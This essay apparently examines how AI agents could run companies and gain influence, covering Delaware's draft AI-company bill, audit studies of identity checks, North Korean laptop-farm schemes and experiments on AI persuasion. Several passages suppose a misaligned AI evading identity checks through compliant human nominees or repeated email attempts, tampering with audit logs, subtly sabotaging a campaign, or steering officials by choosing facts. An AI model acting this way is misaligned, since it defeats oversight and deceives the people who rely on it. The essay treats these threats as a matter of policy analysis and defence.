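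Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures wrote them for companies with members, and courts interpret a single clause in light of the whole law. On this view, a judge would not let a gap in the default rules create a kind of legal person that no legislature had considered.

Scherer is probably right about what a judge would do, because declaring the company dissolved is an easy way to avoid a strange result. But the company would do business until somebody challenged it, and a registry that doesn't ask for members' names wouldn't notice that the last one had resigned. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, repeat a milder version of Bayern's claim, which John Nay had made in *Science* in 2023. They say that nothing in the law of several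 states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge, which falls short of showing that the law permits it.

An AI might not need courts to accept memberless companies, because an ordinary LLC gives it nearly the same control if the one human member signs whatever it produces. But that member can change his mind, close the company, or tell a court what he knows. A memberless company would have nobody in that position, although the AI's developer could still switch the AI off.

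One vendor claims that its agent, Manfred, formed a company in Ohio in 2026. An entry in Ohio's business registry could confirm that the company exists, but not that software decided to form it, because a person could have filed the same paperwork. It would be more useful to know who the company's member is and whether that person can close it.

### The Delaware draft

A Delaware state committee has proposed a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent running its daily business. The bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), was drafted in June for the Delaware General Assembly. It would allow AICs only in a supervised trial, which it calls a regulatory sandbox.

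Every AIC must have exactly one member, who supplies the capital, receives any profits, and appoints an AI agent as manager. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. The member can retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its member, it dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that rule. An AIC also can't be the member of another AIC. Together, these rules exclude both Bayern's memberless company and his pair of companies that own each other.

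The draft is less strict about who owns or controls the member. During the trial, the member must itself be a Delaware company or similar entity, and it must name a human contact. But the contact needn't own anything, and the draft doesn't expressly require the applicant to name its beneficial owner (the human who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity). The committee that admits applicants could ask for this. If it didn't, an AI that already controlled an ordinary LLC through a compliant person might use that LLC as the member and so supervise itself.

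The committee includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or their delegates. The Secretary of State's office has ten business days to review an application and consult other agencies, and the committee normally has 30 days from the filing to decide. That is little time to work out what an unfamiliar AI agent will do with a company. Applicants can ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse, and criminal and consumer protection laws still apply.

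An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. That includes lobbying, publishing and recruitment, so to prevent these the committee would have to turn down applications or set conditions. The company must keep to the purpose stated in its founding document. The Secretary of State can suspend the trial and order the company dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to think it is about to break the law or harm residents. The program lasts 30 months, and each trial lasts at most 24. The act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it.

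The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record. The company behind the test must keep its records, including all the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years afterwards, and officials can inspect them. This would give investigators far more than they usually get from a human manager. The weakness is that the agent writes the signed record itself. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the proposal by the law firm Fasken, cites recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and questions how anyone would verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Fasken also describes encoding limits in the agent and having it check each action against them in advance, but the June draft doesn't require this.

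Before dealing with another business, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has protection from liability, that the test is temporary, and that Delaware does not endorse it. It must also say where to complain. The public would learn much less, because although the company's founding document is public, most of what the member sends to the regulators is exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, says this exemption raises questions about accountability. Officials may share the records with other agencies, federal regulators or a grand jury. A journalist who wanted to know how often AICs had gone wrong would have to rely on what the committee chose to publish.

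### Whether the agent becomes a legal person

Press accounts differ on whether the agent or the company would own property. In September, WHYY News' *‘Not putting brakes on’* reported that the agent itself would be able to own assets and file lawsuits. The Next Web's headline, *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, also attributes legal identity to the agent, but the article describes the company as holding the property.

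Under the bill, property belongs to the company, not the AI agent. An AIC is an entity distinct from its member and can sue and be sued in its own name. The AI agent is its manager and acts on its behalf, as a human manager would. The bill counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager, so rules written for managers can cover software. No clause lets the agent own anything, so if the member replaced it, the company would keep all the property.

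The agent may not be able to start a lawsuit. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an AIC suing at the agent's direction, but one clause of the draft allows only the member to sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. Under that clause, if a customer refused to pay, the agent would have to persuade the member to sue.

The member therefore has a lot of power over the agent, at least on paper. But the agent can decide to pay out profits to the member, which gives the member a reason not to use that power. A member that was getting rich from a misaligned agent might be slow to question it.

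### How far the member is protected

Members of ordinary LLCs don't usually have to pay the company's debts, and the draft extends this protection to an AIC's member. A creditor can't make the member pay just because the AIC was the member's instrument, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Willful" here includes violations the member should have recognized. The member remains liable for its own conduct under other laws, so a victim might still sue the member for carelessly choosing a dangerous agent.

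The capital rules make it harder to assess how well the member is protected from the AIC's debts. To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must have assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has $300,000 and no debts, and a court orders it to pay a victim $2 million. It now needs more than $2.1 million in assets, so it is more than $1.8 million short. One clause requires the member to add enough capital to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and another lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these clauses would make the member cover the whole loss. But a third clause protects the member from having to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which prevails, and the victim could recover $300,000 or $2 million depending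 on the decision.

### Who answers for a hired person

AI agents already hire people, including at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Suppose an agent obtains a box of computer chips by fraud and sends a courier to collect it. The courier thinks this is an ordinary delivery.

Under ordinary American law the courier has probably committed no crime, because theft and similar offences generally require knowledge or intent. Civil law can be stricter with hired people. For example, a contractor who cuts down a neighbour's tree may have to pay for it even if he believed his client owned the land.

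When a person deliberately uses an innocent helper to commit a crime, the law treats that person as the one who did it. This rule works badly if the planner is software, because a court can't convict a program. Prosecutors would need to show that someone involved, such as the person who ran the AI, had the state of mind the offence requires. If everyone was only careless, there might be nobody to convict of fraud.

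The owner of the chips would have a better chance of getting compensation. Courts generally treat software as a tool of the person or company using it, so the owner could sue the business that arranged the collection. Businesses are usually liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, but less often for harm done by independent contractors, and a courier hired for one job is probably a contractor. The owner would therefore do better to sue over the business's own part in the fraud, and would normally have to prove what somebody there knew or intended.

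The Delaware draft deals with this problem by presuming that the agent intended any act it directed another person to take, along with the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that both the agent and the company know whatever the agent can derive from its training, which for a large language model is a great deal. The presumption about intent covers only the agent, but a court would probably extend it to the company the agent acts for. But the member keeps its protection even when the harm comes from someone following the company's directions.

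The courier might still never find out who was behind the job. The draft allows tests only with businesses and other entities, not individuals, so an AIC would presumably hire a delivery firm. The firm would receive the disclosures, but the draft doesn't require it to pass them on to its drivers.

### The argument over the bill

Supporters say AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form would give people who are harmed someone to sue, and that otherwise the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, said at a June committee meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He also said that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

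This is a good argument for making somebody accountable, but a weaker one for limiting their liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Another law professor, Christopher Bruner, told WHYY News that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Critics cited by Fasken point out that human managers are also deterred by the fear of losing their jobs, reputations or freedom. Fines on the company replace little of that deterrence if the manager is software.

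The offshore argument also assumes that an AI with something to hide would choose Delaware's supervised program if it were available. A company that wanted to conceal its purposes would probably avoid the program because of its logs, inspections and committee of senior officials. The bill would therefore mainly expose AIs whose owners already accept supervision.

Delaware's motive is partly financial, since fees and taxes from companies provide about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit" to the state. Texas and Nevada have been competing with Delaware for companies, much as one would expect from LoPucki's argument. Martin Petrin, another law professor, prefers a federal framework because it would prevent states from outbidding each other, according to the French article *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*.

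Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House of Representatives' main investigative committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026, a date given by TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He was also concerned about regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to keep out competitors, according to WHYY News' *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November.

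He had some reason to ask. Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells AI for legal work and leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs. Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. A payment this small is hardly evidence of capture, but the state had declined to tell reporters whether it was paying Norm Ai at all. Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics.

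At the end of November 2026 the bill was still a draft and had not been introduced in the legislature, which returns in January 2027. The state's AI Commission also had questions about it. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the new entity permanent if the trial goes well. The chapter that creates AICs already lets them have individual members and exist indefinitely. The committee, the time limits and the restriction to business customers are in the separate chapter on the trial, so legislators would have to decide which of them to keep.

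## Audit studies of identity checks and money controls

People who want a company often pay a specialist firm to register it. International rules require these firms to verify each customer's identity, and an AI should fail that check because it has no passport. Researchers have posed as customers to test how well firms and banks apply the rule. Criminal cases involving North Koreans who took American jobs under false names provide useful evidence about employers' identity checks.

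### Shopping for an anonymous company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, describe sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, starting in about 2010. They wrote under 21 invented names, always as a consultant who wanted to set up a company to lower his taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential. In each email, they asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They randomly chose which version of the email a firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

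The rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The rule requires that authorities be able to find out who really controls a company. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport.

Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identity documents, and another 26 per cent asked for some proof, but less than the standard requires. About half of the rest complied fully, and the others refused the business.

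About three in five emails got no answer. Some firms might have ignored the email because the customer seemed suspicious, so the researchers wrote to the silent firms again under a new name, asking only whether they were still in business and taking clients. More than 90 per cent ignored that email too, so suspicion was probably not why most of them had ignored the first one.

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to email, on average, until one offered a company without asking for ID. This number is 1 divided by the fraction of all emails that lead to such an offer. In the international sample that fraction was 8.4 per cent, so a customer would need about 12 emails.

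The ranking of countries surprised the researchers. To be offered a company without ID, a customer would need to send about 25 emails in tax havens, 12 in developing countries, and 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Among countries that received at least 25 emails, only Kenya had incorporation firms that were easier to buy from than American ones. Poor countries enforced the ID rule better than rich ones, so cost is probably not what stops rich countries from enforcing it. Rich countries had put a lot of pressure on tax havens to comply, while the United States did not license the firms that sell companies.

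Some versions of the email contained obvious warning signs. One customer came from a country known for corruption and advised on government contracts. Another worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treated as a sign of possible terrorist financing. The table gives the results for the international sample, as percentages of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | No ID required | Certified ID required |
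|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 44.9 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| Terrorist financing risk | 58.1 | 5.4 | 15.3 |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 48.6 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 49.9 | 6.0 | 14.2 |

Fewer firms answered the risky customers, which gives some protection, and the possible terrorist was less likely to get an anonymous company. But the customer with the corruption risk got one about as often as the low-risk customer. Findley and colleagues stress that fewer firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents, but most of that drop is due to firms not replying. Among firms that answered, 34 per cent asked the low-risk customer for certified documents and 33 per cent asked the corruption-risk customer. These firms were therefore no more careful with him, although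 the rules call for extra scrutiny.

Quoting the rule to firms made little difference. In a separate American sample, mentioning the tax authority reduced the share of emails that received offers that didn't require ID from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, so firms may respond to an enforcer they take seriously.

The researchers never bought a company in this experiment. A firm that asked for no identity documents by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, and a bank would normally have made its own checks later. The results therefore measure how easy it is to get an offer, which is only the first step in getting a company that can hold money.

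### A decade of new rules

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. This time 10 per cent led to an offer without ID, up from 8.7 per cent, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The list of firms had changed, so these small differences may not show a real decline, but they show no clear improvement.

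The same paper compares countries' laws in 2010 with how their firms behaved in the first experiment. Firms in countries with stricter laws did better, but the laws account for only about a sixth of the variation between countries (r² = 0.17). Firms in the United States did much worse than its laws would suggest.

Banks' checks should be harder to pass, since governments regulate banks more closely. To test them, the researchers formed real shell companies (companies with no business of their own) and asked for accounts in their names. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 firms that arrange accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless.

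In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that banks hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers. Banks also hardly responded to how much money a customer offered, which would be odd if they were weighing profit against risk. The researchers suggest that banks follow fixed routines. This result suggests that a bank wouldn't look harder at an AI's company just because something about it was strange. It doesn't show that the checks are easy to pass, because a bank that treats everyone alike could still be strict with everyone.

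David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, was harsher. He said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" because staff were just ticking boxes. He was judging how banks apply the rules, not measuring the share of dirty money that gets through.

The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That share is very uncertain, because officials can count what they seize but have to guess the total, which criminals hide. Seizures also leave out money that criminals never tried to bank because they expected a bank to refuse it. Even a perfect estimate would be of limited use here, because these controls aren't meant to stop money that an AI earns lawfully.

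### Who has to name the owner

If the firms that sell companies don't identify their customers, a government could require companies to name their owners directly. The United States tried this and then mostly stopped. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to name each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least a quarter of it. The rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026).

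In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners, which left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the requirement. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) that the change was a relief for millions of law-abiding businesses and would not compromise national security.

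*Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, warns that state rules leave gaps in the information collected about who owns companies. Thirty states ask a limited liability company to name its members or managers, but a manager may not be an owner. Delaware doesn't ask for these names, though it does require the agents who register companies there to take steps to verify their customers' identity. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gaps, but the Treasury rejected the recommendation.

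The exemption may not survive. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn it and stop the deletion (National Law Review, *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, 2026). The Act is still law, and a future administration could bring reporting back (National Law Review, *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, 2026), but it would have to collect again whatever the Treasury had deleted.

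American banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account. This requirement is now the main federal check on the ownership of an ordinary American company, and the Treasury plans to revise it too.

The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, and a 2024 EU law gives access to authorities and to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. Registers have also contained false entries. Findley and colleagues found a "Mr Jesus Christ" in the British register, with "Heaven" as his country of residence. Britain began phasing in identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025, which should stop such entries.

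None of these registers has a good way to record an AI. If a sympathetic user forms a company, owns all of it, and does whatever an AI tells him, he can truthfully enter his own name and show his own passport. An investigator who suspected the company would at least know whom to question, but nothing in the register would make her suspect it.

### North Koreans in American jobs

For years, North Korea has used stolen or invented identities to place remote workers in American companies, although sanctions forbid companies to pay them. Prosecutors have described several of these schemes in detail.

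In October 2026 the Justice Department announced an Ohio indictment over jobs at more than 70 companies in 17 states and the District of Columbia. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the scheme sent about $3 million, or about $40,000 per company, to accounts under North Korean control between 2019 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes an earlier case involving more than 100 companies, at least 80 stolen identities and more than $5 million.

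These cases may be a small part of the total. CBN News' *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* cites a Treasury estimate that North Korea earned more than $800 million this way in 2024. The headline wrongly attributes the money to the network in the Ohio case. If the estimate is roughly right, employers' checks have failed on a large scale. But like the estimates of laundered money, it depends on guesses about what investigators haven't found.

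All of these schemes depended on people inside the United States. Employers send new staff a laptop, which somebody has to receive at an American address. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI, says such helpers solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers can't easily overcome from abroad. The FBI says North Korea also pays Americans to appear in job interviews, and deliberately seeks out people in financial difficulty. Prosecutors say an American shell company was also involved (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

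Police can also act against the helpers, who keep other companies' laptops in their homes, while the workers themselves may be out of reach in another country. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 computers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced* reports eight sentences for such helpers within five months. The last two got 18 months each, while the two men in the $5 million case got nine years and nearly eight years. A Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to the workers got five years, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

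Even so, the Ohio scheme allegedly ran for about six years. Arresting a helper shuts down one address, but the organisers can look for another person who needs money.

### When the hidden party is an AI

An AI would also need helpers, in some ways more than a North Korean worker does. The worker has a face, a voice, and a government that can supply documents and bank accounts abroad, whereas an AI has to borrow a person's identity or use an existing account, such as its employer's.

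But an AI's helper might have less to fear than someone who hosts laptops for North Korea, who risks prison. A person who forms a company and follows an AI's advice about running it may be breaking no law, as long as he doesn't lie to anyone. He might not even think of himself as helping the AI, and the bank would be dealing with an honest customer.

An AI could also make many attempts, since Global Shell Games got its offers by email alone and an AI can write emails very cheaply. If each firm decides independently and 8.4 per cent of emails lead to an offer without ID, the chance of at least one offer from 25 emails is 1 − 0.916²⁵, or about 89 per cent. Halving the failure rate to 4.2 per cent lowers the chance to about 66 per cent, but sending 50 emails brings it back to 88 per cent, so this check is a weak barrier to an AI that can keep trying.

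Later checks are harder to attempt repeatedly. For example, an AI that needs a person to appear on camera has to find that person first. The North Korean cases suggest that having to find people slows an organised effort and leaves evidence, but doesn't stop it.

Several companies have proposed ways for AI agents to identify themselves. Google announced a payment system in September 2025 in which a user digitally signs a record of what an agent may buy. A month later Visa announced one that lets a shop check an agent's digital signature to confirm that Visa recognises the agent. The Delaware draft addresses the same problem through law by requiring an AI-run company to have a member and a human contact.

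If a payment goes wrong, these schemes could help a bank work out who authorised it. They are much weaker against an agent that hides its identity, because it can use its owner's login or have a person submit the payment. Shops and banks could refuse every agent without a signature, but they would first have to recognise it as an agent.

Researchers could test this the way Findley and colleagues tested the sellers of companies. Banks that had agreed to take part would receive applications from people, from AI agents that identify themselves as such and from AI agents that pretend to be people, without being told which was which. The main measure would be how many of the agents pretending to be people get an account.

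## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have run large experiments to measure how well AI can persuade people. Typically, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

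### AI against expert human persuaders

The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

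Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
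| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI (several leading models) | – | An instruction to argue with facts | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had good reasons to try hard, since they had chosen the issues themselves and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

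The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the average number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

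This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, not by understanding people better. Its advantage might shrink in a meeting where everyone speaks at the same pace, though the researchers tested only text. The chat's rules may also have held the humans back by preventing them from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. A donation is better evidence of influence than a changed rating. But this request was easy to agree to, because the participants had only just received the money and few people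 object to helping children.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another pound about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

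The charity still had the earlier donations, though. An AI that wants a payment or a signature only needs someone to stay persuaded until they act, but one that wants votes next year needs the effect to last much longer or has to repeat the conversation.

### Who would gain power

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Companies, political campaigns and governments with the best models could use them in place of professional persuaders. If every side had equally good models, power could instead go to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. But the researchers also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

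If several rival campaigns used the same misaligned model, it would have some of the developer's power. It could make a slightly weaker case for the side it opposed, and that side's campaign might never notice. The researchers mention that a misaligned AI could also influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this.

### What makes a model persuasive

The information-heavy style used in these experiments came from an earlier, larger study in *Science*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues.

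Larger models were generally more persuasive, but later training mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from using persuasive AI.

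Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, even when the model knew the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. An AI that had read someone's private messages for a year might gain more from tailoring. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

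These facts were often wrong. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information reduced the accurate share of its claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all the conditions they tested.

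But false claims don't seem to make AIs more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things without becoming more persuasive. Fact-checking could therefore expose some persuasive AIs, but it wouldn't stop one that carefully selected true facts. Ordinary readers may not notice which claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

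Models were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear benefit from interaction or from tailoring messages to the reader. The *Science* result on interaction deserves more weight because its sample was much larger, but the disagreement suggests that the benefit depends on how the conversation works.

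In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a companion study in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It found similar persistence but a much smaller initial effect, probably because people already knew the candidates well.

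Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages with a chatbot moved people 2 to 3 points towards the candidate it argued for, and that about a third of this effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points.

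Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but they still changed their ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Requiring AI to identify itself may therefore help investigators more than it protects readers.

### Why real campaigns persuade so few voters

By contrast, experiments in real American general elections have found that campaigns persuade very few voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns used letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits to voters' homes. In the last two months before an election, contact had practically no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose. Kalla and Broockman's best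 guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

They suggest two reasons. By election day, voters have usually heard most of the information they care about, so a campaign has little to add. Voters also know which party each candidate belongs to, and for most people that decides their vote. Contact many months before an election often changed people's answers when researchers asked them right afterward. But the effect faded before the vote, and the same methods usually stopped working as the election got closer.

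The AI experiments may partly be measuring this early, temporary kind of persuasion. Participants hear one side at length and answer soon afterwards, before anyone can argue back. Kalla and Broockman tested persuasion by people and advertisements, not chatbots, so a much better persuader might still have an effect where they found none. However, party loyalty and voters' familiarity with the arguments would limit an AI too. If a canvasser changes almost no votes, an AI three times as effective will also change very few.

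Votes on particular policies are easier to influence. In the ballot-measure experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, campaign contact changed the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. An AI might therefore be most persuasive on narrow questions with no party label, such as payment rules and subsidies, where money also seems to have the most influence.

A misaligned AI could also search for the people who are easiest to persuade. One canvassing organisation, Working America, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find such voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. Such experiments are expensive for canvassers. An AI that already talked to millions of users could run them cheaply, but it would need a way to learn how people's opinions changed.

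### An illustration: from one conversation to an electorate

The following calculation shows how a large effect on willing participants could become a small effect on an electorate. Suppose an AI campaigns in a referendum on a policy with no party label, and talks to voters a month before the vote.

| Factor | Value | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Effect just after a conversation | 12.9 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
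| Reach: voters the AI can contact | 30% | Assumption |
| Attention: those contacted who hold a full conversation | 10% | Assumption |
| Persistence: effect left after a month | 40% | Rounded from Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Opposing messages: effect left after the other side campaigns | 50% | Assumption |

The average effect across the electorate is

12.9 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.08 points.

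This is less than a hundredth of the original effect, and would matter only in an extremely close vote.

The result depends most on how many voters the AI reaches and how many of them engage with it, and the experiments measure neither. If 60 per cent of voters already used the AI and half of those discussed the referendum with it, the result would be ten times as large, at about 0.8 points. If those conversations also took place the day before the vote, when almost none of the effect would have faded, it would be about 1.9 points. An AI that people already use every day could therefore shift the vote much more than one that has to approach strangers.

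The calculation also assumes the factors are independent, but people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. The persistence figure may already reflect the effect of some opposing messages that participants saw during the month, in which case the calculation counts that effect twice.

The result is also measured in points of agreement, not votes. Someone whose agreement rises from 20 to 33 will probably still vote against the policy. In the 2026 experiments, however, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with the human persuaders.

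### From changed opinions to institutional decisions

An AI that wants a contract or a rule change may only need to persuade a few officials or board members rather than an electorate. These decision-makers should be harder to influence than paid participants in experiments, who spend 15 minutes on a subject that may be new to them and face no consequences for changing their answer. An official usually knows the subject, hears from colleagues and rival interests, and may have to explain the decision in writing. A board member who is persuaded still needs a majority of the board to agree.

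In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (about 7 points). The participants were members of the public, so the advantage may be smaller still with someone who has worked on a subject for twenty years.

On the other hand, an AI assistant doesn't need a campaign to reach an official who already uses it and pays attention to its answers. Suppose she asks it to compare three suppliers. She reads the whole answer because that is her job, and signs the contract the same afternoon, before the effect has time to fade. The AI can influence her decision by choosing which facts to include, without changing her values or winning an argument with her, and she may not have time to check them all. The electorate calculation could greatly understate an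 AI's influence in such cases.

The best protection may come from how the office makes decisions. A colleague who compares the suppliers independently could notice what the AI left out, but not if he asks the same AI. The office could require the official to record her own reasons before she reads the AI's recommendation. The experiments provide little evidence about such procedures because each participant decided alone.

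None of the experiments asked an official to act against her own interests, either. Giving away part of an unexpected pound costs very little, whereas approving an unsafe contract could end an official's career. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and that prediction therefore remains largely untested.

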